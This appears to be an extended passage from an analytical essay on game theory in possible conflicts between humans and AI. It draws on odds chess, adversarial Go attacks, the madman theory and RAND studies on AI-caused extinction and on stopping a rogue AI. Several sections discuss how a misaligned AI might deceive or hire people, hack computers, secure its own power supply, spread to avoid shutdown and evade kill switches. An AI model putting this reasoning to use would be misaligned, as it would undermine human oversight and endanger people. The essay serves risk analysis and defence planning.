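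An AI has to predict people from what it has learned about them, and it has plenty of data to learn from. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) alone uses more than 90,000 human decisions in over 2,400 simple two-player games. A widely used AI could also learn by trying the same approach on thousands of people, though not twice on the same person in exactly the same situation.

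Language models have tended to overestimate how far people reason. Alekseenko and colleagues had five models play Nagel's guessing game 50 times each against imagined students. Their average guesses ranged from 2.80 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.24 for GPT-4o mini, a small model that came closest to the best guess of about 24. Among older Llama models, the 70-billion-parameter version guessed 34 on average, above the best guess, while the 405-billion-parameter version guessed 18, below it. However, the prompt told each model that it had the same skills as its opponents, so some of the low guesses may come from poor imitation of a student rather than poor prediction.

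The models adjusted their guesses to descriptions of their opponents. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 24.92 on average against people described as scoring low on a test of careful reasoning, and 0.38 against people described as scoring high.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models against records of real human players. In a guessing game where the models could see the averages from earlier rounds, the best model won 17 per cent of the time. Whether that is a good result depends on the size of the group, since ten equally skilled players would each win 10 per cent. General capability predicted success poorly. GPT-4.1 won 17 per cent of its games, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 per cent.

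Individuals were also hard to predict. The best model was off by an average of 17.7 points on a 0-to-100 scale when predicting a person's next move from their earlier moves in various economic games. General-purpose models also understated how much people differ, with the leading ones reproducing only 53 to 70 per cent of the spread in human answers.

A model's role-play can understate how well it predicts people in general. When Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro play one person again and again, the distribution of its first moves differed from the human distribution by an average of 21.3 points. The difference fell to 5.4 points when they asked it to describe how a whole population would choose. This ability would be more useful for predicting how the public would react to an AI's demands than for predicting what one official would decide.

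Better instructions can also produce better predictions from the same model. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason at different levels, and chose the mixture of copies that best matched fewer than 200 human choices in an earlier experiment. They then generated 883,320 new games and had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500. In the average game, the mixture assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o did without the instructions, and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did. The method should also work with models stronger than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a misaligned AI could use it as easily as an economist could.

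People change their behaviour when they know they are playing against a machine. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 72 people played a three-player guessing game against other people and then against language models. Against the models, the share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent, and the average guess fell by about 6 points. An AI that had learned about people only from their games with each other would have guessed too high.

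## Being hard to predict

A player can gain by predicting its opponent and by being hard to predict itself. An AI might be unpredictable because it chooses at random, because it is cleverer than the people trying to predict it, or because it seems irrational. These kinds help in different situations, and not all of them make it harder to reach a deal.

### Choosing at random

In matching pennies, players A and B each show a penny, heads or tails, at the same moment. A wins B's penny if the coins match, and B wins A's if they differ.

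| Matching pennies | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| A shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose B shows heads 60 per cent of the time. If A notices and always shows heads, A wins 60 per cent of the rounds and loses 40 per cent, so B loses 0.2 pennies a round on average. If B instead tosses a fair coin to choose each time, A wins half the rounds on average and B loses nothing, however clever A is and even if A knows about the coin. B's choices must be random as well as evenly split. If B alternated between heads and tails, B would show each half the time but would lose every round once A noticed.

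In a penny-matching game, choosing between the two options at random with equal odds protects a player from being exploited but wins nothing on average, even against a weak opponent. In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) had 30 volunteers play two games of 150 rounds against a computer. In one game, the computer estimated how many steps ahead each person was reasoning, updated the estimate after every round, and beat 27 of the 30. In the other, it chose at random, and its average score stayed close to zero.

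Random choice can also limit the harm a cleverer attacker does. Suppose humans can guard only one of two sites, and an AI will attack one of them. Humans lose 3 if the AI successfully attacks the power station and 1 if it successfully attacks the data centre, and an attack on a guarded site fails. If humans always guard the power station, the AI attacks the data centre and they lose 1. If they choose at random, guarding the power station with a probability of three in four, they lose 0.75 on average whichever site the AI attacks, even if it knows these odds.

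This protection depends on keeping each choice secret. If the AI could read the guards' orders, it would always attack the unguarded site, and humans would lose an average of 1.5. They would then do better to guard the power station every time.

Likewise, in any two-player zero-sum game small enough to solve, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a certain average result, however intelligent the opponent is. In 2015 researchers came very close to such a solution for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker, with a program called Cepheus. Even after playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, an opponent who always made the best possible reply to Cepheus could not be certain of being ahead (University of Alberta, 2015). But a war between humans and AI would be far too complicated to solve in this way.

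### How well people and language models randomize

People are bad at producing random sequences. They usually switch too often and leave out long runs of the same item. In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021), students played 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that looked for patterns in their moves, and only 3 of 51 beat it. The researchers told a second group what the program was doing and asked them to be as random as possible, but only 4 of 48 won.

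Each student started with 100 points, gaining one for each round won and losing one for each round lost. The two groups finished with averages of about 76 and 79. Yet when Wong and colleagues measured how far a computer could compress the students' moves, the average result was statistically indistinguishable from that for computer-generated random sequences. A player's moves can therefore pass one test of randomness and still be predictable enough for the player to lose. The students had only half a second to make each move, so people with more time might do better.

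Experts come closer to the equilibrium. A tennis player who serves in different directions should win equally often with each, because otherwise the player could gain by using the best one more often. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's results fitted this prediction closely and women's somewhat less so. The results of higher-ranked players fitted it better. But Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, calculated that most elite servers could significantly improve their chances of winning by choosing directions differently.

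Language models have a similar weakness, although they generate text by random sampling. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the likelier letter all 960 times. With access to a random number generator, it chose the less likely letter 179 times, close to the 166 expected from the stated probabilities.

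Showing the models their earlier choices did not make their later ones random. Foster had Gemma 4 make 48 series of ten choices and told it to pick each letter half the time. Every series contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would split evenly in only about a quarter of them. An opponent who had seen the first nine choices in a series could therefore have predicted the tenth with certainty.

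Foster also had the models play a version of matching pennies in which one player's prize for matching on a particular option was up to eight times the base prize. In equilibrium, that player still chooses each option half the time, because the right mix depends on what the opponent stands to gain. If the player chooses the option with the large prize more often, the opponent can foresee this and avoid it. When the prize was at its largest, all six models chose that option at least 95 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment, 96 per cent of people chose it too.

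Many of the models worked out the equilibrium and then picked one option anyway. Access to a random number generator helped only the models that used it. Even with access, four of the six were predictable enough that an opponent could earn about 4 to 14 per cent more than in equilibrium. Any such gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, was too small to detect. None of the six was its developer's strongest model, and a more capable system might use the generator more consistently.

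Random choice gives the more capable side little lasting advantage. It helps an AI against people who trust their instincts, but those people can roll dice instead. It also doesn't help in every game. In the stag hunt, both hunters do worse by tossing coins than by reliably hunting together.

### Why a stronger mind is hard to foresee

A chess computer is hard to predict even if it never chooses at random. The essay *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to explain why. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they could not have predicted every move.

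Vinge had encountered the problem as a writer. He once proposed a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) describes how science-fiction writers came to feel "an opaque wall" when they tried to imagine the future after such minds existed.

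The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses that the outcome an agent brings about can be predictable even when its individual actions are not. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot tell which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. To predict this, he needs to know only that the friend wants to get there and is able to.

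*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

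The proof does not rule out all prediction. Someone might predict most of a system's decisions and miss only the few that made it superior. People could also learn what an AI would do by running a copy of it, even if they couldn't work out the decision themselves. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict decisions better than chance, and concludes that AI can be made safer but not completely safe.

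The proof also does not apply to very simple games. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw at noughts and crosses against a perfect player. But this protects the weaker player only if the stronger one cannot act outside the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a machine playing noughts and crosses is also part of the wider world. If it could get onto the internet, it might pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

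### Whether opacity itself helps

Being hard to predict is not the cause of a strong player's success. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks its chess moves at random, using the probabilities a spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator is equally unsure what either program will do next, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, it has probably found something the spectator missed, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

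The advantage therefore comes from skill, and unpredictability is mostly a side effect of it. Arbital notes that even a program less competent than a person may find strategies nobody expected, because it searches options that people rarely consider.

Opacity may still make a strong opponent harder to resist. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes it as a major challenge in dealing with a misaligned superintelligence, since people could foresee its success but not its actions. The argument that they would have no defence runs as follows:

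1. The AI is better than humans at planning.
2. Humans therefore cannot predict its plan.
3. Humans can defend themselves only against a plan they can predict.
4. Humans therefore cannot defend themselves against the AI.

The third premise is false as it stands. Someone who wanted to stop Yudkowsky from catching his flight would not need to know the route, since they could take the car keys or wait at the airport. Without knowing an AI's plan, people could likewise cut its power, limit which machines it can reach or back up what it might destroy. They would also have some idea of what to protect. Omohundro argues that most goals lead an AI to seek resources and guard against shutdown, which suggests that its targets would include chips, electricity and off-switches. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen's point that the laws of physics rule out some plans for any agent, however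 intelligent.

A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. Suppose there are twenty ways to attack a system, and its defenders have blocked nineteen. An attacker that picks one at random succeeds 5 per cent of the time, while an attacker that can find the unblocked way in succeeds every time. Blocking known attacks one by one therefore works much less well against a capable attacker than its success against ordinary ones suggests. But if all twenty attacks depend on the same electricity supply, and defenders can cut it off in nine cases out of ten, the capable attacker's chance of success falls to 10 per cent.

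That calculation assumes the defenders are right about what every attack needs. Arbital gives the example of showing a drawing of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century. They would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know the physics that makes it work. An AI might likewise have a plan that people would not recognize as an attack even if they saw it. It might also stop needing the shared supply, for instance by securing its own generators.

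The argument therefore shows that humans could not be sure of their defences, but not that the defences would fail. How much this matters depends on how many of the AI's options rely on things people don't yet understand, which is hard to estimate in advance. Being hard to predict can also hurt the AI, since uncertainty about an opponent's strength is one cause of war.

### A reputation for irrationality

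A player may also benefit if others think it is irrational. The Cold War strategists Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling analyzed this idea, now called the madman theory. Fortune (2026) traces it back to Machiavelli but associates it most closely with Richard Nixon, who thought foreign leaders would concede more if they believed his extreme threats.

The theory addresses a problem with threats that would hurt both sides. Suppose a leader demands that an opponent give up something worth 10, and threatens a war in which each of them would lose 100. A sensible leader would not start that war over so small a prize, so the opponent ignores the threat. But if the opponent thinks the leader might be mad enough to carry it out, giving in may be the better choice.

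But with these numbers, a concession is worth making only if it lowers the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points. The next table uses invented percentages to show how a reputation could help at first and then hurt.

| How the leader seems | Chance of war if the opponent refuses | Chance of war if the opponent concedes | Opponent's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 2% | 0% | Refuse |
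| Somewhat erratic | 30% | 5% | Concede |
| Very erratic | 60% | 55% | Refuse |

Opponents believe a very erratic leader's threats, but not the implied promise to leave them alone once they give in. They may even attack first. Like other shows of toughness, seeming mad is therefore more dangerous in a stag hunt than in a game of chicken.

### Whether seeming mad has helped leaders

Nixon's experience does not support the theory. According to Tufts University, his attempts to seem mad won no concessions, and neither Ellsberg nor Schelling had recommended that a president do this. A signal of madness can fail because the other side takes it for something ordinary. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri have argued that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev did not understand what Nixon was trying to signal with his nuclear posturing.

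A single president's failure is weak evidence, however. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) was the first statistical test of the theory across many cases, and it used news reports to measure how mad leaders seemed. It looked at both crises and general deterrence, which means discouraging other countries from starting a dispute at all. It found that a reputation for madness harmed general deterrence. But leaders may get this reputation because they are already in many disputes, which makes such results harder to interpret.

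McManus's explanation matches the reasoning in the table. According to an abstract published by the business school CEIBS for *Crazy Like a Fox? Evaluating the Limits of the Madman Theory in International Politics*, a reputation for madness makes threats more credible but makes it harder to commit to peace, especially when that reputation is very strong.

The strategy may work in narrow circumstances. Tufts University reports McManus's finding that it helps leaders who seem mad because their goals are extreme, rather than their methods. It also helps if they seem mad about one situation rather than in general. A plausible reason is that an opponent can satisfy a leader who is fanatical about one province by conceding it, whereas no concession will reliably satisfy a leader who might do anything.

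The political scientist Joshua Schwartz points out that a leader who appears unstable may also lose support at home, from the public, legislators and military officers.

### What unpredictability would cost an AI in deals

An advanced AI could easily randomize its moves in a fight when that helped and still keep its contracts, so being unpredictable need not make it a worse partner. The exception is when people decide whether to trust the AI by running copies of it. As the earlier trust game showed, such tests may stop helping if they reveal only how likely the AI is to cooperate.

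A more capable AI would be more opaque, whether or not it wanted to be, and this could harm it much more. In that trust game, Alice gains 25 if the AI cooperates and loses 100 if it defects. If she cannot examine it, she should trust it only if she thinks it is more than 80 per cent likely to cooperate. An AI that intended to cooperate would get no deal if its reasoning was too obscure for her to be that confident. It could offer a smaller deal in which she risked losing only 25, which would lower the confidence she needed to 50 per cent. It could also choose plans that people could check, even if those plans worked less well.

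The effect of a reputation for irrationality is harder to predict. An AI with a single extreme goal and otherwise steady behaviour would resemble the leaders whom the madman strategy sometimes helps. People could see what it wanted and what would satisfy it, unless it always wanted more. But Goldstein notes that AI systems often behave in surprising ways in new settings, which would make an AI look erratic in general. If people could still switch it off, looking erratic might persuade them to do so.

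An AI that ran as many copies would find such a reputation especially hard to contain. Foster points out that an opponent who learns one copy's habits may be able to use them against the others. People would probably also generalize from one copy's reliability to that of the rest, so a copy that broke an agreement for no apparent reason could make it harder for all the others to reach agreements.

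## Superior skill against superior resources

In most conflicts with AI, humans would start with nearly all the physical resources, including the armies, the factories and the data centers the AI runs on. An AI's chance of winning, and so its decision whether to attack, depends on how far its skill can make up for this disadvantage.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which an AI has if its technology and other strengths would let it take over the world completely. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the opposition, since technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also take much more than destroying it, because a ruler has to be safe from later attacks.

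Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call it "a dicey affair" to try to counter or contain one. Their research institute makes a similar case in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI progress will not stop at human ability. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.
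2. An AI far above human ability would be much better than people at science, planning and persuasion, and would think much faster.
3. It could use these skills to gain physical power, for example by hiring or deceiving people, breaking into computers and inventing weapons.
4. Humans would not recognize what it was doing in time to stop it.
5. A misaligned AI of this kind would therefore win a conflict with humanity.

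The third and fourth premises are the hardest to assess, because even a brilliant plan needs people or machines to carry it out. Researchers can at least use games to measure how much material a given advantage in skill is worth.

### Chess with missing pieces

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, to play this way against people. Ratings are the standard measure of a player's strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. International masters have usually reached a rating of 2400, and grandmasters 2500.

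Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event in which 19 strong players each had 90 minutes per game, plus 30 seconds per move, against Leela. Leela moved quickly, ran on home computers and usually started without a rook. The table compares the event's results with those of Leela's much faster games that year against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

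| Leela without a rook | Slow games | Fast games |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each human | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Usually 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move |
| Opponents' average rating | 2166 | 2714 |
| Leela's wins, draws and losses | 18, 8, 5 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rating that Leela's results imply | 2321 | 2909 |

Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these programs, estimates that a slow game is fair for a player rated about 2400 if the engine starts without a rook, and for one rated about 2600 if it starts without a knight. Leela's results were almost 600 points better in the fast games than in the slow ones, although faster play usually lowers a human's performance by only about 500 points.

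The handicap can be even larger in fast games. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 games against a version of Leela that gave up its queen for one of the human's knights. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored more than 86 per cent in the first 300 games, when most players had three minutes per game with no time added per move. Kaufman then added one second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest fast players in the world, finished ahead, 20 points to 14.

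Leela wins these games by keeping the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains that Leela will choose a move that a person is likely to answer badly, even if a perfect opponent could punish it. A perfect opponent would win every game that Leela started a rook down. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores above 90 per cent.

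The best defence against a more skilled opponent is to make the game simpler. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games, includes a comment from someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess. After several attempts, this player beat Leela, which had started without its bishops and knights. The player traded pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that the player could check each one. In a conflict with an AI, defenders might similarly disconnect machines and close accounts so that they have fewer routes to watch.

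The online results probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning often stop playing or choose a harder handicap, and many players copy its fast pace. The Jerusalem games are better evidence, since the players had prize money at stake and plenty of time to think.

### The blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A much weaker player can sometimes beat a superhuman one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to defeat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

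"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs", a paper presented at a conference in 2023, describes a program trained to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. The program was otherwise so poor at Go that amateurs could beat it. By the time the paper appeared, human experts had learned to use the same trick without a computer's help and could beat several superhuman programs with it.

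The attack won 72 per cent of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, far more than it needed to outplay any human.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training a new attacker against each improved program.

| Defence | Against the original attack | Against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
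| Practice on hand-made examples of the trick | Never lost | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Lost only a few per cent of games | Lost up to 90% of games, or 42% with very deep search |
| A different type of neural network | Not designed for this attack | Still lost to ring attacks |

The new attackers took little computing power to train. The one that beat the first defence needed 8 per cent of what the defence had used. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original trick, which a human beginner can learn to avoid in a few minutes.

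These results suggest that a system can be much better than people at a task overall and still be worse in some situations. An AI could be superb at planning and still have a weakness that humans could exploit. But the attackers found KataGo's weakness by playing a huge number of games against an unchanging copy of it, and humans could do the same only with an AI they could copy. An AI could also look for weaknesses in human institutions and computer security, and Tseng and colleagues' experience suggests that fixing one weakness may leave many similar ones.

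### How a war differs from a board game

Leela without a rook still controls fifteen of its sixteen pieces. An AI on a company's servers might start a war with no soldiers, factories or laboratories, and would have to acquire them while its opponent tried to stop it. Its handicap could therefore be much larger than the loss of a queen. The handicap would shrink if people gave AI systems control of weapons, robots and power grids before any conflict began.

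The rules of chess are fixed, so neither player can invent a new piece, and both can see the whole board. In a war, the side that is better at science could invent new weapons, which would favour a more capable AI. The AI could also prepare in secret, especially if people could not understand its plans. But each of Leela's moves has a known effect, while an AI would have to test a new weapon, and the tests might fail or reveal the weapon. Humans in a war can also do things that the rules of chess forbid, such as turning off the opponent's computer.

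Kaufman's challenge barred players from using a chess program. A weak player with an extra rook and a good program would almost certainly beat Leela. In a real conflict, humans could use any AI systems that stayed loyal to them, which might close much of the gap in skill. The opposing AI could also recruit human allies by paying them or lying about its aims.

People also get many attempts at odds chess, whereas humans who lost a war for control of the world would probably not get a second attempt. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and said that earlier practice against Leela had helped. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* recounts an eventual win over the program with an opening line some 250 years old.

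Some of these differences favor humans and others favor the AI, so chess results don't establish either side's odds in a war. The games do show that, contrary to a common intuition, intelligence can beat a large material advantage. They also suggest that humans would do much better in a slow, simple conflict than in a fast, complicated one.

### Whether an AI could wipe out humanity

In 2025, researchers at RAND studied whether an AI that wanted to kill every human could succeed. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the study. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widespread. They then tried to disprove it by examining how an AI might use three existing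 dangers.

| Danger | RAND's finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Exploding all of the more than 12,000 warheads would be a catastrophe, but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. |
| Disease | A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. |
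| Climate change | Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if the AI could have them produced without anyone stopping it. |

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that causing human extinction would be extremely hard for an AI but not impossible. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that created the danger, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. The team expected it to fail if it lacked any one of these.

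Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could kill people with simple technology, as governments have done in many genocides, and would be in no hurry. This reply is strong if an AI can take control in the first place, because RAND's obstacles mostly arise from free people noticing the danger, hiding from it and fighting back.

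The study therefore offers little reassurance about who would win a conflict. An AI could defeat humanity by ending its control over the future and still leave billions of people alive. RAND's list is more useful as a guide to defence, since three of its four items are abilities that people could try to keep from an AI.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three ways humans could respond to a dangerous AI that has spread, or soon will, to computers around the world. Each response might work worldwide, and the United States might be able to carry it out quickly and alone. Vermeer lists what would have to be true for each to succeed.

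The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, ordinary building materials might protect many computers indoors. The attack could do more harm to humans than to the AI by cutting off their electricity, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

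Shutting down the internet would be almost as difficult. One method would be to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. American organizations run most of these servers, and most lookups would probably fail after about a day without them. But an AI could store the addresses and use them directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Any shutdown would also hamper the people trying to coordinate a response, and it would contain the AI but not remove it.

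Vermeer thinks the third option, using other AI systems, is more likely to work than the others, though still speculative. One type of program would spread across infected machines and use up the computing power that the AI needed. Another would hunt the AI down and delete it. Humans could run the hunter in entire data centres, while the AI would be limited to computers it could break into. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might itself be hard to control.

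Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. His findings show that counting each side's resources can mislead, because humans depend on the power grid and the internet they own and cannot destroy them without hurting themselves. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which would do far less harm if humans acted before the AI had spread.

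Acting early requires knowing what is happening. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to establish who was responsible. AI companies are building emergency off-switches, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

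### Copies, speed and coordination

An AI would have some advantages even if it were no cleverer than a person. In the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity by working together in very large numbers. Copies of one system could also share what they learned.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and each copy of its AI needs ten, so the company can run 10,000 copies. If each copy works ten times as fast as a person and never stops, it does as much in a week as 42 people working 40 hours each. Together, the copies do the work of 420,000 people.

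Numbers can matter more than quality in a fight. In a model of battle that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it and how effective each one is. A side's strength equals the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters. To match 10,000 human-controlled armed robots, an AI with 1,000 would need each of its robots to be 100 times as effective. With 5,000, each would need to be only four times as effective.

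Extra workers may help an AI soonest in cyberattacks. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason such attacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease the shortage.

However, every copy needs hardware. If the AI in the example escaped from the company and could seize only 1,000 chips elsewhere, it could run 100 copies instead of 10,000, and those 100 would produce as much as about 4,200 people. That is still a large organization, but it would be much weaker than a government with its own data centres. Energy is another limit. MIRI stresses that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, but accepts that computers currently use energy far less efficiently than brains do. A large-scale AI would therefore need a lot of electricity, which would make it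 easier to find and cut off.

Faster thinking also does not speed up physical processes. Suppose a new weapon would take humans ten years to develop, with five years of thinking and five of building and testing. An AI that thought 100 times as fast would still need a little over five years. If it planned well enough to need only a fifth as much building and testing, it would finish in just over one year. Much of the disagreement about premise three is about how many experiments intelligence can replace, which probably varies by field. Writing software to break into a computer requires almost no waiting, while building a chip factory requires a great deal.

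### Ants and people

Critics of the bargaining models object that humans negotiating with a vastly stronger AI would be like ants negotiating with people. The ants' main problem is that people may build a road over their nest without considering them, and a theory of fair bargains would not help with that.

The comparison of humans facing an AI to ants facing humans is partly misleading, because ants cannot talk to people, keep an agreement or work for wages, and humans could do all three for an AI. But being able to talk would not help humans against an AI that neither needed nor feared them.

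Salib and Goldstein largely accept this, but reply that AI will probably spend a long time in the middle range of power first. MIRI disagrees, arguing that AI systems have tended to pass quickly through the level of the best humans at each task, and that a general AI is unlikely to stay at that level for long either.

Chess offers some support for both sides. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, yet in 2025 an international master who started a rook ahead still had an even chance against an engine in a slow game. A machine can therefore be far more skilled than people and still be beatable if it starts with less. But serious work on training the chess engine Leela to play with fewer pieces began only around 2023, and within about two years it was beating top grandmasters in fast games after starting without a rook. The long delay may have been due mostly to a lack of effort, whereas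 companies are putting enormous effort into general AI.

The length of the middle period also depends on human choices. It lasts as long as people can deny the AI something important, such as chips, electricity or access to laboratories, and they could give up that control long before the AI was able to take it. Even a short middle period would matter a great deal, because humans would have something to offer and the power to refuse. But any agreement they reached then would protect them later only if the AI kept to it after it no longer had to.

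## Commitment, and when seeing further is a handicap

An AI that could bind itself to keep an agreement would be easier to trust, and it could also use that ability to force an opponent to give way in a contest. Foresight, however, can be a handicap. In the game of chicken, a player can lose by being too good at predicting its opponent's choice.

### The driver who sees too much

In the earlier table for chicken, both drivers get 3 if they swerve and 1 if they crash, while a driver who swerves alone gets 2 and the other gets 4. Suppose an AI can perfectly foresee what a human driver will do, and the human knows it:

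1. If the human swerves, the AI foresees this and drives on, since 4 is more than 3. The human gets 2.
2. If the human drives on, the AI foresees this and swerves, since 2 is more than 1. The human gets 4.
3. The human therefore drives on, and the AI has to settle for 2.

If neither could foresee the other's choice, each could swerve half the time at random and get 2.5 on average. The AI's foresight lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises the human's by 1.5. Foresight would help the AI if it were secret, because against a human who still swerved half the time, the AI would get 4 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 3.

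The political scientist Steven Brams named this the paradox of omniscience. In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), he uses game theory to study how a being with godlike powers would fare against an ordinary person. The chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* covers the 78 different games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In chicken and five others, neither player has a dominant strategy, and the ordinary player gets its best outcome while the omniscient player does worse. This happens only if the ordinary player knows that the other is omniscient.

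All six games have two pure-strategy equilibria. When one player can foresee the other's move, the player whose move is foreseen in effect chooses the equilibrium. This doesn't hurt the player with foresight in the stag hunt, where both players prefer the same equilibrium, but it does in chicken, where they prefer different ones.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, give a formula for a predictor that is right with probability *p* and acts on its prediction. By this formula, the human's average payoff in chicken is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) for driving on and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) for swerving, so driving on is better whenever *p* is above one half.

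If a crash is worth −10 instead of 1, the human should drive on only if the AI is right more than about 87 per cent of the time. Better prediction can then greatly reduce the AI's payoff. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the human swerves and the AI averages 3.8, but at 95 per cent the human drives on and the AI averages only 1.4. The AI would still get no more than 2 if it ignored its predictions and always swerved.

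Foresight helps when the predictor's best reply to defiance is to punish it. Brams and Kilgour argue that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a game of this kind, rather than a game of chicken as many analysts have thought. In their model, the United States would rather bomb the Soviet missiles than let them stay, but it prefers a blockade if the Soviet Union is going to withdraw them. If Soviet leaders expect the Americans to foresee their choice, they withdraw the missiles, because keeping them would bring an air strike, their worst outcome, while withdrawing brings a compromise, their second best.

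Brams and Kilgour infer the American preferences partly from what the Kennedy brothers said, including Robert Kennedy's statement that "if they did not remove those bases, we would remove them". Such a threat is weak evidence of what a government would have done. Preferences also matter when an AI predicts people well. Humans can exploit its foresight only if it would do better to give way than to fight when it foresees that they will resist.

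### Changing the rules

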